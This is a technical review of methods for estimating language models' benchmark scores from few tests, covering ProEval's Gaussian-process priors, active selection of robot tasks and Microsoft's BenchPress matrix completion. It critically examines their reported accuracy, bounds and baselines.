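Statisticians call this Bayesian quadrature. Averaging very uncertain forecasts for single prompts can give a precise overall estimate if the leftover errors are independent. With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.36 on each, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.011 if the errors were independent. If they had a correlation of only 0.1, the average's standard deviation would be about 0.115, ten times as large. The precision of the estimate depends heavily on covariances that may be too small to notice in individual pairs of prompts.

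The evaluator picks the next prompt by asking which one would reduce $\text{Var}[S]$ the most. The reduction from testing $x$ is

$$\frac{c_t(x)^2}{k_t(x, x) + \sigma^2}, \qquad c_t(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j k_t(x, x_j).$$

A good choice is therefore a prompt whose score is correlated with the scores on many others. We can add a third prompt to the example, with the same variance of 0.04 but no correlation with the other two. Testing the first prompt would reduce the variance of the three-prompt average by 0.0109, while testing the third would reduce it by only 0.0036. Once the first has been tested, testing the second would reduce the variance by only 0.0027, because the first result already provides most of the same information. The third prompt would still reduce it by 0.0036, so it is the better one to test next.

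None of these numbers depends on whether the model passed or failed. Huang and colleagues mention this as a convenience, since the evaluator can choose a batch of prompts in advance and run them in parallel. They criticise earlier methods for testing every model on the same fixed subset of questions, which can miss an unusual model's particular weaknesses. Their own estimation procedure partly shares this problem, because past data fix the sequence of prompts, and even a strange result from the new model changes only the estimate.

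A separate part of ProEval does use results to choose prompts. It looks for prompts that the model is predicted to fail and that have a high remaining variance. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of the chosen prompts, compared with 17% of randomly drawn ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the shares were 30% and 7%. Choosing prompts this way is useful for finding faults, but the 48% is not an estimate of the model's overall failure rate. In a further version, a language model writes new prompts that resemble the likely failures. Four co-authors checked 80 generated questions and found that the generator's own answer was wrong on eight.

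### Two sources of covariance

If other models have already taken the benchmark, the evaluator can calculate the prior from their scores. The expected score on each prompt is the past models' average score on it, and the covariance between two prompts is the sample covariance of their scores across those models. This requires every past model to have answered the same prompts.

The calculation has a simple interpretation. Let $y_i(x)$ be the score of past model $i$ on prompt $x$, and $\bar y(x)$ the average of the $N$ past scores. The prior is then equivalent to

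$$f(x) = \bar y(x) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\big(y_i(x) - \bar y(x)\big), \qquad w_i \sim N(0, 1).$$

The new model behaves like the average past model plus a mixture of the ways past models differ from that average. A few tests are enough to estimate the mixture and then forecast the new model's performance on every other prompt.

For a benchmark with no past results, Huang and colleagues apply a Matérn kernel to text embeddings of the prompts. Under this standard formula, the covariance between two prompts' scores shrinks as the distance between their embeddings grows. One version uses the embeddings unchanged and assumes an expected failure score of 0.5 for every prompt. Another uses a small neural network, trained on results from other benchmarks, to move prompts with similar scores close together. The network also supplies the expected scores.

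Past scores and embeddings can give very different estimates of how similar two questions are. For example, two arithmetic questions may look alike even though one contains a trap that only some models fall into. The scores would show that difference if enough models had answered both questions, but the embeddings might not. Truong and Koyejo's result on question embeddings is a reason for caution about using embeddings this way, although errors on single questions may partly cancel in an average.

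Huang and colleagues support their assumption of shared structure with covariance patterns from five models. The patterns exclude questions on which all five scored the same and show only the 25 questions with the highest average covariance and the 25 with the lowest. This is weak evidence, because if only one of the five models failed question A and only one failed question B, there is a 1 in 5 chance that it was the same model even if the questions are unrelated. The sample correlation would then be exactly 1. Also, sorting questions by covariance produces visible blocks even in random data.

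Their comparison of models is more convincing. All pairs of models had positively correlated scores on StrategyQA and on SVAMP, another set of mathematics problems, so questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. But this mostly supports using past models' average score on each prompt as the expected score for a new model. It doesn't establish that a new model will deviate from that average in the same patterns as past models did.

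### Results on benchmarks with past scores

The experiments cover 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 items each. Five test reasoning or knowledge: GSM8K, SVAMP, StrategyQA, GQA (questions about images) and the professional law questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the other four, the models judge whether comments, conversations or images are harmful, and a model fails an item when it disagrees with the human label. The budget is 1% of each dataset, or 7 to 20 prompts.

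The main comparison concerns Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each method, the table gives the absolute difference between the estimated and actual failure rates, in percentage points. The last row is the unweighted average over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Random sampling | Past models' scores | New benchmark, raw embeddings | New benchmark, tuned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of conversations) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 | 25.2 |
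| DIVE (safety of images) | 10.8 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU, professional law | 6.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| SVAMP | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| ToxicChat (toxic user messages) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.9 |
| Average | 6.7 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

Given past models' scores, ProEval beat random sampling on all nine datasets. Most of the improvement came from the prior. When Huang and colleagues used the same prior but drew the prompts at random, the average error was about 2.7 points, which was 4.0 points lower than with plain random sampling. Choosing the prompts by expected variance reduction reduced the error by another 1.2 points.

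The well-known claim that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples comes from four of the nine datasets (Jigsaw, GSM8K, MMLU and GQA) and from this one model. The sample count is the smallest number of tests at which the error was one percentage point or less. ProEval often reached that threshold after one or two tests, but after 1% of the prompts, its error was above one point on three of those four datasets, as the table shows. On those three, the error either had not yet fallen to one point or had fallen that low and risen again.

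In practice an evaluator couldn't use this threshold to decide when to stop, because checking it requires knowing the true failure rate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that evaluators usually run such a procedure once, without knowing the right answer. They would have to use the posterior variance to judge when the estimate is good enough.

If an estimate is off by only one point after one or two pass/fail results, those results also can't have contributed much to its accuracy. The average of similar past models must already have been close. The main comparison doesn't include a forecast from past models alone, which would show how much the tests contribute.

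Random sampling is also at a disadvantage with so few prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently fails about 4% of the GSM8K problems. Several estimates that round every forecast to pass or fail are off by exactly 4.2 points, which is the error they would have if they predicted no failures. A random sample of 13 problems can only give a failure rate of 0%, 7.7%, 15.4% and so on, so its error is at least 3.5 points. Any method that starts from a sensible guess can beat that. A fairer comparison would be with a method that combines the 13 results with the other models' average.

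### Results on benchmarks without past scores

The results on new benchmarks are much weaker. With raw embeddings, ProEval had a smaller error than random sampling on six datasets and a larger one on DICES, StrategyQA and SVAMP. With tuned embeddings, it beat random sampling on four datasets (DIVE, Jigsaw, StrategyQA and SVAMP) and did worse on the other five. Both versions had a slightly larger average error than random sampling across all nine datasets, mainly because their errors on DICES were 25 points or more. Without DICES, their averages would be 4.7 and 5.0 points, against 6.3 for random sampling.

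Huang and colleagues are too generous in describing the six wins out of nine as "strong generalization". ProEval chooses prompts deterministically, so each of its figures is the error of a single estimate, while each figure for random sampling is an average over five runs. If errors are roughly normal, a single estimate no better than a random sample would still beat the average random error about 57% of the time, because a few large errors pull the average up. At that rate, we would expect about five wins out of nine, and six or more around 42% of the time.

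The two versions also succeeded on different datasets. Tuning reduced the error on StrategyQA from 13.4 points to 2.2 but increased it on ToxicChat from 0.3 to 9.9. An evaluator with a new benchmark can't tell which version will work without testing many more prompts.

Better embeddings seem to help. In a small comparison of four embedding models on StrategyQA, using 50 tested prompts and raw embeddings, the errors ranged from 4.3 to 9.0 points. Random draws in the failure search found a failure rate of 17%. At that rate, a random sample of 50 prompts would have an average error of about 4.3 points, so only the best of the four models matched random sampling.

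Another experiment used results from DICES, a text dataset, to build a prior for DIVE, an image dataset. After 15 tests the error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.1 without the earlier results. Huang and colleagues call this preliminary, and the experiment covered only one pair of datasets.

The researchers also tried adding the model's written reasoning to the embedding of each question. One way of combining the two reduced the error on six of seven datasets. But the model produces this reasoning only when it attempts a prompt, so the evaluator would have to run it on every prompt in the benchmark. The method would then save only on grading, which can still be the larger cost if humans do it.

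Unlike any of these versions, random sampling gives an average that converges on the true rate as the sample grows, whatever the correlations between prompts. A small random sample can still be far off, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) describes random subsets of a benchmark as often performing well but unstable. On a new benchmark, random sampling has an error of known typical size, while the error of these versions could be smaller or, as on DICES, several times larger.

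### When past models are misleading

The prior assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the past models. If it doesn't, the borrowed evidence can make the estimate worse, which is called negative transfer.

Huang and colleagues built priors for two target models on GSM8K from every possible pair of past models. The worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best pairs, and the best pair differed between the two targets. They take this as proof that past models need to be filtered.

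However, the factor of 100 compares the largest error with the smallest, and the smallest can be tiny by luck, because with many pairs to choose from, one pair's estimate will probably be very close to the true rate. Priors from two models are also unusually fragile. Across two models, any two questions on which they disagree have a sample correlation of exactly +1 or −1, so a single test shifts the forecasts for all such questions at once. An evaluator who used all the available past models without filtering wouldn't normally see an error 100 times as large.

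To address this, ProEval first groups models by their question-by-question results on other benchmarks, using a Gaussian mixture model (a statistical method that divides points into overlapping clusters). It then builds the prior only from past models in the target model's cluster. If the cluster has fewer than three past models, it makes no estimate.

They tested these rules on 78 combinations of model and benchmark, with 20 tested prompts each:

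| Past models used | Estimates made | Mean error (points) | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the target | 78 | 2.77 | 1.31 |
| Target's cluster only | 78 | 3.94 | 1.25 |
| Target's cluster, with abstention | 61 | 2.74 | 1.09 |
| All, abstaining unless one has a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the target | 36 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

Filtering without abstention increased the mean error, because small clusters sometimes left the evaluator with only one or two past models. Abstention brought the mean back to its unfiltered level by dropping 17 cases. The table's figures imply that those cases had a mean error of about 8 points under the cluster prior, so abstention did remove bad estimates. Testing whether the filter itself helps would require the error from using all past models on the 61 remaining cases.

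The filter also needs the target model's results on other benchmarks. When a model has none, Huang and colleagues use all past models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error over the nine datasets was about 1.9 points without the filter, not much worse than the 1.5 with it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash resembles many of the past models.

ProEval's estimates were less accurate for less typical target models. For Gemma 3 12B, a small model, ProEval with past scores had an error of 29.8 points on GSM8K, against 6.3 for random sampling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the set, it was worse than random sampling on four of seven datasets. It was also sometimes worse for newer models. For Gemini 3 Flash, its error on DICES was 18.4 points, against 6.0 for random sampling. But for GPT-5, it beat random sampling on all nine datasets.

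Methods that don't use Gaussian processes can also have this problem. *Anchor Points* (2023), which selects a small set of representative questions, found that correlations from past models didn't carry over well to unusual targets. It recommends including past models from many different families, whereas ProEval narrows the set to models like the target. Both approaches can make sense, because a diverse set is more likely to include something similar to an unknown model, while an evaluator who already has results from the target can use them to choose similar models.

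### Certainty from a small number of past models

A covariance matrix estimated from $N$ models has rank at most $N - 1$, because the deviations from the average in the mixture formula sum to zero on every prompt, so only $N - 1$ of them can vary independently. If the tests had no noise, $N - 1$ well-chosen prompts would determine the whole mixture, and the posterior variance would be zero for every prompt in the benchmark.

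The smallest cluster that the abstention rule accepts has three past models. With that few, two noise-free tests would fix the forecasts for all 1,319 GSM8K problems, and the posterior margin of error would be zero. With 15 past models, 14 such tests would be enough, fewer than the 20 allowed for GQA. Assuming some noise keeps the stated variance above zero, but it can still become very small after a few tests.

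That certainty comes from the assumption that the new model is a mixture of old ones. The covariance from past scores includes no variance specific to the target task, whereas an exchangeable prior always keeps some. In their main tables, Huang and colleagues report the size of the errors but not how often the posterior's range contained the true failure rate. An evaluator would need that figure before trusting the range.

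If every past model solved a question, that question's variance and its covariance with every other question are zero. The formulas then keep its expected failure score at 0, even if the evaluator tests the new model on that question and the model fails. Likewise, a question that every past model failed stays at 1. The method therefore can't detect when a new model solves a question that all past models failed, or fails one that they all solved. Adding a separate source of variance for each question would at least let a direct test change that question's score.

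Huang and colleagues do prove a bound on one kind of error. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap between the estimate from the learned prior and the estimate from the true prior is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{M\,(\kappa + \sigma^2)}{\delta}\cdot\frac{1 + t + 2L + 2\sqrt{tL} - 2/N}{N - t - 2}}, \qquad L = \log\frac{4M}{\delta},$$

where $M$ is the number of prompts, $t$ the number of tests, and $\kappa$ an upper limit on the prior variance of any prompt. They also prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated draws of models from the assumed population.

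Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only if there are many more past models than prompts. On GSM8K, with 13 tests and 15 past models, $N - t - 2$ is zero and the bound doesn't exist. For pass/fail scores with $\kappa = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it would take about 1.6 million past models to get the bound below 100 percentage points. They reply that a developer may have a great many past models, since every saved checkpoint from every training run counts. But checkpoints from one run resemble each other closely, and the proof treats past models as independent draws. They also say, reasonably, that the method can be accurate even when the bound is loose, but in that case the experiments are the only evidence of its accuracy.

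The bound also doesn't cover the more worrying error, which arises when the new model comes from a different population than the past ones. Both estimates that the bound compares depend on the assumption that the population is the same.

### Choosing which robot tasks to test

The same approach is attractive in robotics, where each test takes time and someone has to reset the scene by hand. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied how to evaluate several robot policies (programs that control a robot's actions) on many tasks without testing every combination. Their example is that a policy that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange in a similar scene.

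Anwar and colleagues infer the correlations between tasks from the written instructions. A language model turns each instruction into an embedding, and a small neural network predicts a distribution of outcomes for each pair of policy and task. At first the embeddings depended too heavily on nouns, so two different actions on a milk carton had more similar embeddings than the same action on two objects. The researchers corrected this by giving the verb a weight of 0.8 and the full instruction 0.2. The right measure of similarity depended on what makes a task hard for a robot, and they had to supply that knowledge themselves.

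To choose the next trial, they estimate how much they would learn from it about a policy's outcomes on a task. They run the network ten times with random parts switched off and look for tasks on which the ten predictions differ. They then divide this expected information by a factor that grows with the effort of switching tasks, so they can choose a slightly less informative trial if it uses the scene already on the table. ProEval has no such term, and Huang and colleagues leave differences in cost to future work.

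Anwar and colleagues tested the method by replaying existing results, including 81 tasks with five policies from one robotics project and 29 tasks with four policies from another. They also used 50 simulated tasks. Embeddings of the instructions predicted performance better than random task labels did, but embeddings fitted to the full set of results did better still, so the instructions captured only part of what the tasks had in common. The benefit was clearest where many tasks differed only in the object, such as picking up milk or shrimp.

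For the same amount of evaluation effort, choosing trials by expected information estimated average performance better than choosing them at random. It was only marginally better at estimating the full distribution of outcomes, especially early on, when there was little data. The distribution matters because two robot policies with the same average can carry very different risks, for example if one usually succeeds but sometimes fails badly. Anwar and colleagues also caution that their way of measuring the network's uncertainty has not been rigorously tested, and that the alternatives they tried overfitted the few results available at the start.

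## From tested benchmarks to untested benchmarks: Microsoft's BenchPress

ProEval needs at least a few results from the model on the benchmark in question, but evaluators often have none. Suppose a developer has published a new model's scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam-style questions, but a customer cares about a benchmark of software tasks that has been run on other models and not on this one. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) includes this case in its definition of benchmark prediction.

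*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents BenchPress, a Microsoft Research method that uses published scores to predict how models would score on benchmarks they haven't been tested on. It starts with a score matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and many empty cells. Predicting the empty cells from the filled ones is called matrix completion, and recommendation systems use it to guess how a viewer would rate a film. BenchPress needs only total scores, unlike methods that estimate a model's latent abilities from its answers to single questions.

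### The score matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos first collected scores from the release posts, technical reports and similar documents for a few recent models. These usually list competitors' scores too, so the researchers added every model mentioned and repeated the search until no new ones appeared. They then filled some gaps from public leaderboards. The raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 7.6% of its cells.

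The researchers merged near-duplicates, such as the same model at several settings, because the method could otherwise copy one row from another and look more accurate than it was. They then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. The final matrix, from May 2026, has 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells.

The published scores come from tests run under different conditions. Random variation between runs can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and different evaluation software can change it by more than 5. BenchPress therefore predicts roughly the score someone would report for a model, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

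A more serious problem is that scores may not be missing at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos test BenchPress by hiding published scores and trying to recover them, but a user wants scores that nobody has published. If developers tend to leave out benchmarks on which a model does unexpectedly badly, BenchPress's errors on the missing scores will be larger than its errors in these tests, and an experiment that uses only published scores can't detect this.

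### Two factors

A matrix has rank 2 if two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to reproduce every cell. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the score matrix has approximately rank 2.

The BenchPress researchers hid some scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors. The error was lowest with two. In a stricter test, they removed the 17 newest models from the training data and predicted each one from older models and two thirds of its own scores, so the predictions couldn't draw on other recent models. Two factors still did best when the scores were in log-odds. With raw percentages, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

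They also looked at blocks of the matrix with no empty cells, where two factors explained 97.6% of the variance among 42 models on four benchmarks and 95.9% among six models on 13 benchmarks. Two factors must explain at least half of the variance on any four benchmarks and at least 40% among any six models, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The test on hidden scores is better evidence, because a third factor could have improved those predictions and didn't. But there may still be a third factor that would need a fuller matrix to estimate.

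The first factor is general capability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it, and GPT-5.5 ranks near the top on it and Llama 3.2 1B at the bottom. The second factor separates long-context and coding benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics. It doesn't measure strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a higher value on it than the much newer GPT-5.5. It may partly reflect model generations, because several benchmarks at the search and mathematics end are recent.

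### The prediction recipe

BenchPress fills an empty cell in four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to log-odds. The few scores on other scales, such as Codeforces programming ratings, stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting the average of its known scores and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. Fit a statistical model that gives each model an average level and two factor values, and each benchmark two weights.
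4. Use the fitted values to predict the empty cells, then reverse steps 2 and 1 to turn the predictions back into ordinary scores.

After step 2, every benchmark has an average of zero, and the formula for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ reduces to

$$\hat x_{mb} = a_m + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $a_m$ is the average of the model's known standardised scores, $u_m$ contains its two factor values and $v_b$ contains the benchmark's two weights. The predictions therefore use three numbers for each model, although the average and the factor values can partly overlap. The fit chooses $u$ and $v$ to minimise

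$$\sum_{\text{known cells}} (x_{mb} - \hat x_{mb})^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_m |u_m|^2 + \sum_b |v_b|^2\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The second term is a penalty on large values, which stops the fit from explaining every accident in a model's few known scores.

There is no direct formula for the best $u$ and $v$ together. But if the benchmarks' weights were known, an ordinary regression on a model's known scores would give its factor values. Regression could likewise find each benchmark's weights if the models' factor values were known. The software starts from random numbers and alternates between the two regressions, a procedure called alternating least squares. It averages the results of ten random starts.

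### A small example

The invented matrix below has one empty cell. Scores are in log-odds relative to each benchmark's average. For simplicity, the example leaves out a separate term for each model's average level.

| Model | Science | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | ? |

Two numbers, the level $g$ and the lean towards coding $d$, describe each of the first three models. The science score is $g$, the coding score is $g + d$ and the mathematics score is $g - d$. Model A has $g = 1$ and $d = 1$, model B has $g = 1$ and $d = -1$, and model C has $g = -2$ and $d = 0$.

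Model D's science score gives it a level of 1.5, and its coding score then implies a lean of −1. Its predicted mathematics score is $1.5 - (-1) = 2.5$, or 92% if the benchmark's average is 50%. Averaging D's two known scores would give a prediction of 1.0, or 73%, and miss its lean towards mathematics.

This calculation treats the two known scores as exact. With the penalty of 0.1 on $g$ and $d$, and the benchmarks' weights held fixed, the best values become $g = 1.30$ and $d = -0.73$, and the forecast drops to 2.02, or 88%.

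### The prior behind the factors

The penalised forecast is also the posterior mean under a prior in which scores are correlated. Suppose that, before any test, the evaluator treats the two factor values as independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and assumes that each score includes noise with variance 0.1. Updating on D's science and coding scores again gives a forecast of 2.02. In general, the penalty on the factor values equals the noise variance divided by their prior variance.

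The benchmarks' weights determine the correlations. With a prior variance of 1, the covariance between two benchmarks, apart from noise, is

$$v_{b1}v_{b'1} + v_{b2}v_{b'2}.$$

In the example, science has weights (1, 0), coding (1, 1) and mathematics (1, −1). Science and mathematics have a covariance of 1, but coding and mathematics have a covariance of 0, so the evaluator could not use a coding score alone to predict a mathematics score. The coding score helps only once the science score is known. From science alone, the forecast for D's mathematics score is 1.36, or 80%. D scored lower on coding than on science, which suggests a lean towards mathematics and raises the forecast to 88%.

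The Bayesian calculation also gives a margin of error. The posterior standard deviation is 0.63, so the 95% range for D's true success rate on mathematics runs from about 69% to 96%. BenchPress's fit produces only a single number, and it treats a benchmark's weights as known even when only eight models have been tested on it.

### Accuracy on hidden scores

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining scores. The median error was 4.6 points. Predicting the benchmark's average for every model gave a median error of about 10 points, so using the factors cut the error by more than half. Several of the 84 combinations of method and score conversion they compared did almost as well, so the exact choice wasn't critical.

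The method also worked on tables from other sources. On an updated matrix from August 2026, the median error was 4.4 points. On scores from HELM, a public collection of language model evaluations, it was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median. On another collection, Every Eval Ever, it was 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for the same baseline.

Half the errors are larger than the median of 4.6 points, and some are much larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide, and their 95% intervals are about 35. If all errors followed a single normal distribution with this median size, a 95% interval would be only about 27 points wide.

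The forecasts are often good enough to rank two models on a benchmark. Among pairs with at least one hidden score, using predictions for the hidden scores gave the correct order 84% of the time, rising to 92% when the true scores differed by five points or more. Leading models' scores often differ by less than that.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 predict each hidden score, using the target model's known scores and five similar models as examples. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt included the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it didn't. Memorized published results may have lowered the first figure, so it isn't a clean test of forecasting. Without names, GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress but cost more to run.

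Another approach is to train a network to complete matrices in general. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained such a network, MatrixFormer, on over a million artificial matrices, many of them built from a few factors. The artificial data act as the prior, and the network outputs a probability distribution for each empty cell without further fitting.

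With a budget of 15, MatrixFormer explained more of the variance in language models' scores than kernel ridge regression, a standard prediction method, on two matrices, including a BenchPress matrix from February 2026. It explained less on two others, one for the subjects of the MMLU exam and one for MTEB, a set of tests for text embeddings. Beating kernel ridge regression on an older BenchPress matrix doesn't show that MatrixFormer is better than the BenchPress recipe. Saha and colleagues leave evaluating its probability distributions to future work, so its margins of error still need checking.

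### Five chosen benchmarks

If two factors describe most of a model's scores, a developer might run only a few benchmarks and predict the rest. To find a good set, Zeng and Papailiopoulos added benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the prediction error. The first five were GPQA Diamond, HLE (a set of very hard academic questions), Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles). Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaced HLE, Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1 with Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had a median error of 4.55 points.

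Errors will probably be larger in practice, partly because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks for their low error on this matrix and then reported the error on the same matrix. Some of the five's advantage is probably luck that wouldn't repeat with a new set of models. The researchers acknowledge this and advise against treating the five as a permanent list.

They also count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Revealed scores on five benchmarks can make up at most 420 of the 2,604 scores, or 16%. If all 420 were revealed, the overall median error of 3.93 would be about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict. Assuming those errors are roughly normal, their median would be about 5 points.

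### Newly released models

The test on new models resembles real use more closely. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each model, they revealed one, five or ten scores at random and predicted the others, using only those scores and data from models released earlier. They chose the 27 models by release date and by whether each had more than 20 known scores, before looking at the errors.

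Revealed scores again count as zero error, which matters more here because ten scores can be a large part of a model's record. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 known scores. The median of 21 errors is the 11th smallest, so with ten zeros it is the smallest of the 11 real errors. Grok 3 Beta's reported median error after ten scores was 0.5 points, compared with 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points for the three models with more than 60 known scores.

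The last column below gives a rough correction for a typical model in the test, which has 34 known scores. It estimates the median for the scores BenchPress had to predict, assuming roughly normal errors.

| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Share of errors set to zero | Approximate median of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 3% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 15% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 29% | 4.7 |

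The improvement from one score to five is mostly real. Much of the improvement from five to ten comes from the zeros, and the corrected error after ten scores is close to the 4.6 points found in the main test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's statement that ten scores "tighten this to 2.57 points" therefore understates the error on benchmarks that a developer hasn't run.

### What the predictions depend on

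Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether 16 factors affected prediction accuracy, some by comparing benchmarks or models and others by removing data and predicting again. They treated a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time under both error measures.

Microsoft's researchers removed, for each target benchmark, every other benchmark whose correlation with it was at least 0.85, and the predictions got worse. This supports the idea that BenchPress uses correlations between benchmarks, although removing many benchmarks also leaves less information about each model. A fairer test would compare this result with the effect of removing the same number of weakly correlated benchmarks.

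Some of the strong correlations are accidental. For most benchmarks, the best match had a correlation above about 0.95, but some of these correlations come from only five models. GDPval, which covers professional work, and WideSearch, a web search benchmark, have a correlation of 0.99 across five leading models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against reading this as evidence that the two kinds of task are related. Two unrelated benchmarks with five models in common have about a 7% chance of a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative. With 50 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one such match is 97%, assuming independence.

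Models' scores were easier to predict when another model in the matrix had a very similar pattern of scores. The researchers also divided the 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third after revealing three scores for each model. Training on the oldest third gave larger errors than training on the middle third. This is a reason to keep the matrix up to date, but not a reason to remove old results, because the test replaced newer models with older ones instead of adding older ones to a current matrix.

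Removing all models from the same developer had no significant effect at the 1% level. Zeng and Papailiopoulos take this as a sign that BenchPress relies on similar score patterns and not on who made the model. They may be right, but one of the two p-values was 0.011, which is so close to the threshold that it is weak evidence of no effect.

### Removing a whole category

In another test, the researchers removed all other benchmarks in the target's category, for example every other mathematics benchmark when predicting a mathematics score. This had no detectable effect on accuracy across 43 target benchmarks (p = 0.83 and 0.73). The result suggests, but does not establish, that BenchPress can predict scores in a domain without any results from it.

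The test doesn't show that, because other models' scores on the target benchmark stayed in the matrix. Suppose the target is a new model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. After the removal, BenchPress still has dozens of other models' scores on AIME 2025, including some from models with science and coding results similar to the new model's. These scores show how hard the competition is, how widely models differ on it and how strongly it depends on each factor. Only the new model's own position is missing, and BenchPress can infer much of that from the model's scores in other categories.

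If a domain were new to all models, the target benchmark's column would be empty. With no scores to fit, the penalty would set both of the benchmark's weights to zero. The formula would then predict that the model is as far above or below average as it usually is. BenchPress couldn't turn this into a score without further assumptions, because it would have no average or standard deviation for the benchmark.

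Another experiment comes somewhat closer to testing predictions in a new domain. For 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid ten scores and varied how many other models' scores on the same benchmark BenchPress could use.

| Other models' scores on the target | Median error (points) | Median width of the 80% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 23 |
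| 20 | 4.7 | 23 |

The interval was about 40% wider with five scores than with twenty. The experiment didn't test fewer than five, and it kept other benchmarks from the same domain in the matrix throughout. An evaluator who wants a rough forecast for a new benchmark would probably benefit a lot from running even a handful of existing models on it.

### When to trust a prediction

To identify the safer predictions, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained small neural networks to estimate each prediction's error. One group of inputs measures how much BenchPress and other good prediction methods disagree about a score. The other describes the data behind the prediction, including the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark, the spread of the benchmark's scores and the strongest correlations. The median error was 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error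 and 2.51 points for the two fifths with the lowest.

A prediction can have a small error without being very useful. Scores are easier to predict on benchmarks where most models perform similarly, so for some of the trusted cells, the benchmark's average may have been nearly as accurate as BenchPress's prediction. The test results don't show how much more accurate BenchPress was than the average on the trusted fifth.

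The researchers also use the estimated errors to make prediction intervals, with a method called conformal prediction. They divide each error in the other test groups by its estimated size and find the value that 90% of these ratios fall below. Multiplying a new prediction's estimated error by that value gives the margin on each side, so predictions with larger estimated errors get wider intervals. The network with both groups of inputs produced 90% intervals 27.0 points wide, barely narrower than the 27.4 points from the network that used only disagreement between methods.

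These intervals are reliable if the new cell is exchangeable with the hidden ones, which may not be true of an unpublished score or a score from an unusual new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list models without a close match in the matrix as a limitation of the method, and describe the reliability estimate as a practical addition that needs a better statistical basis.

### Models stronger than their predecessors

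Evaluators may most want to understand the new models that least resemble earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Like ProEval, these methods run a model on some of a benchmark's questions and predict its score on the whole benchmark. The simple method of choosing questions at random and using regression to predict the missing answers beat most of the more elaborate ones.

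All the methods depended on the target models being similar to those in the training data. When the target models were stronger, accuracy fell markedly, and few methods beat the average score on the sampled questions. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that consistently beat this average for stronger models, but its gains were modest, and it also worked better for models similar to those in the training data. They conclude that benchmark prediction fails "at the evaluation frontier", where evaluators need it most.

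BenchPress's results on new releases look more encouraging, but many of those 27 models weren't stronger than all earlier models. They include small versions such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, which came out alongside or after much stronger models. With one revealed score, the median error was 4.3 points for GPT-5 nano and 14.0 for GPT-5. In the main test, higher-scoring models were easier to predict than weaker ones, but the matrix for that test also contained other strong models from around the same time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend observational scaling laws, a method designed for this kind of extrapolation, for predicting a stronger model's scores when only weaker models are available.

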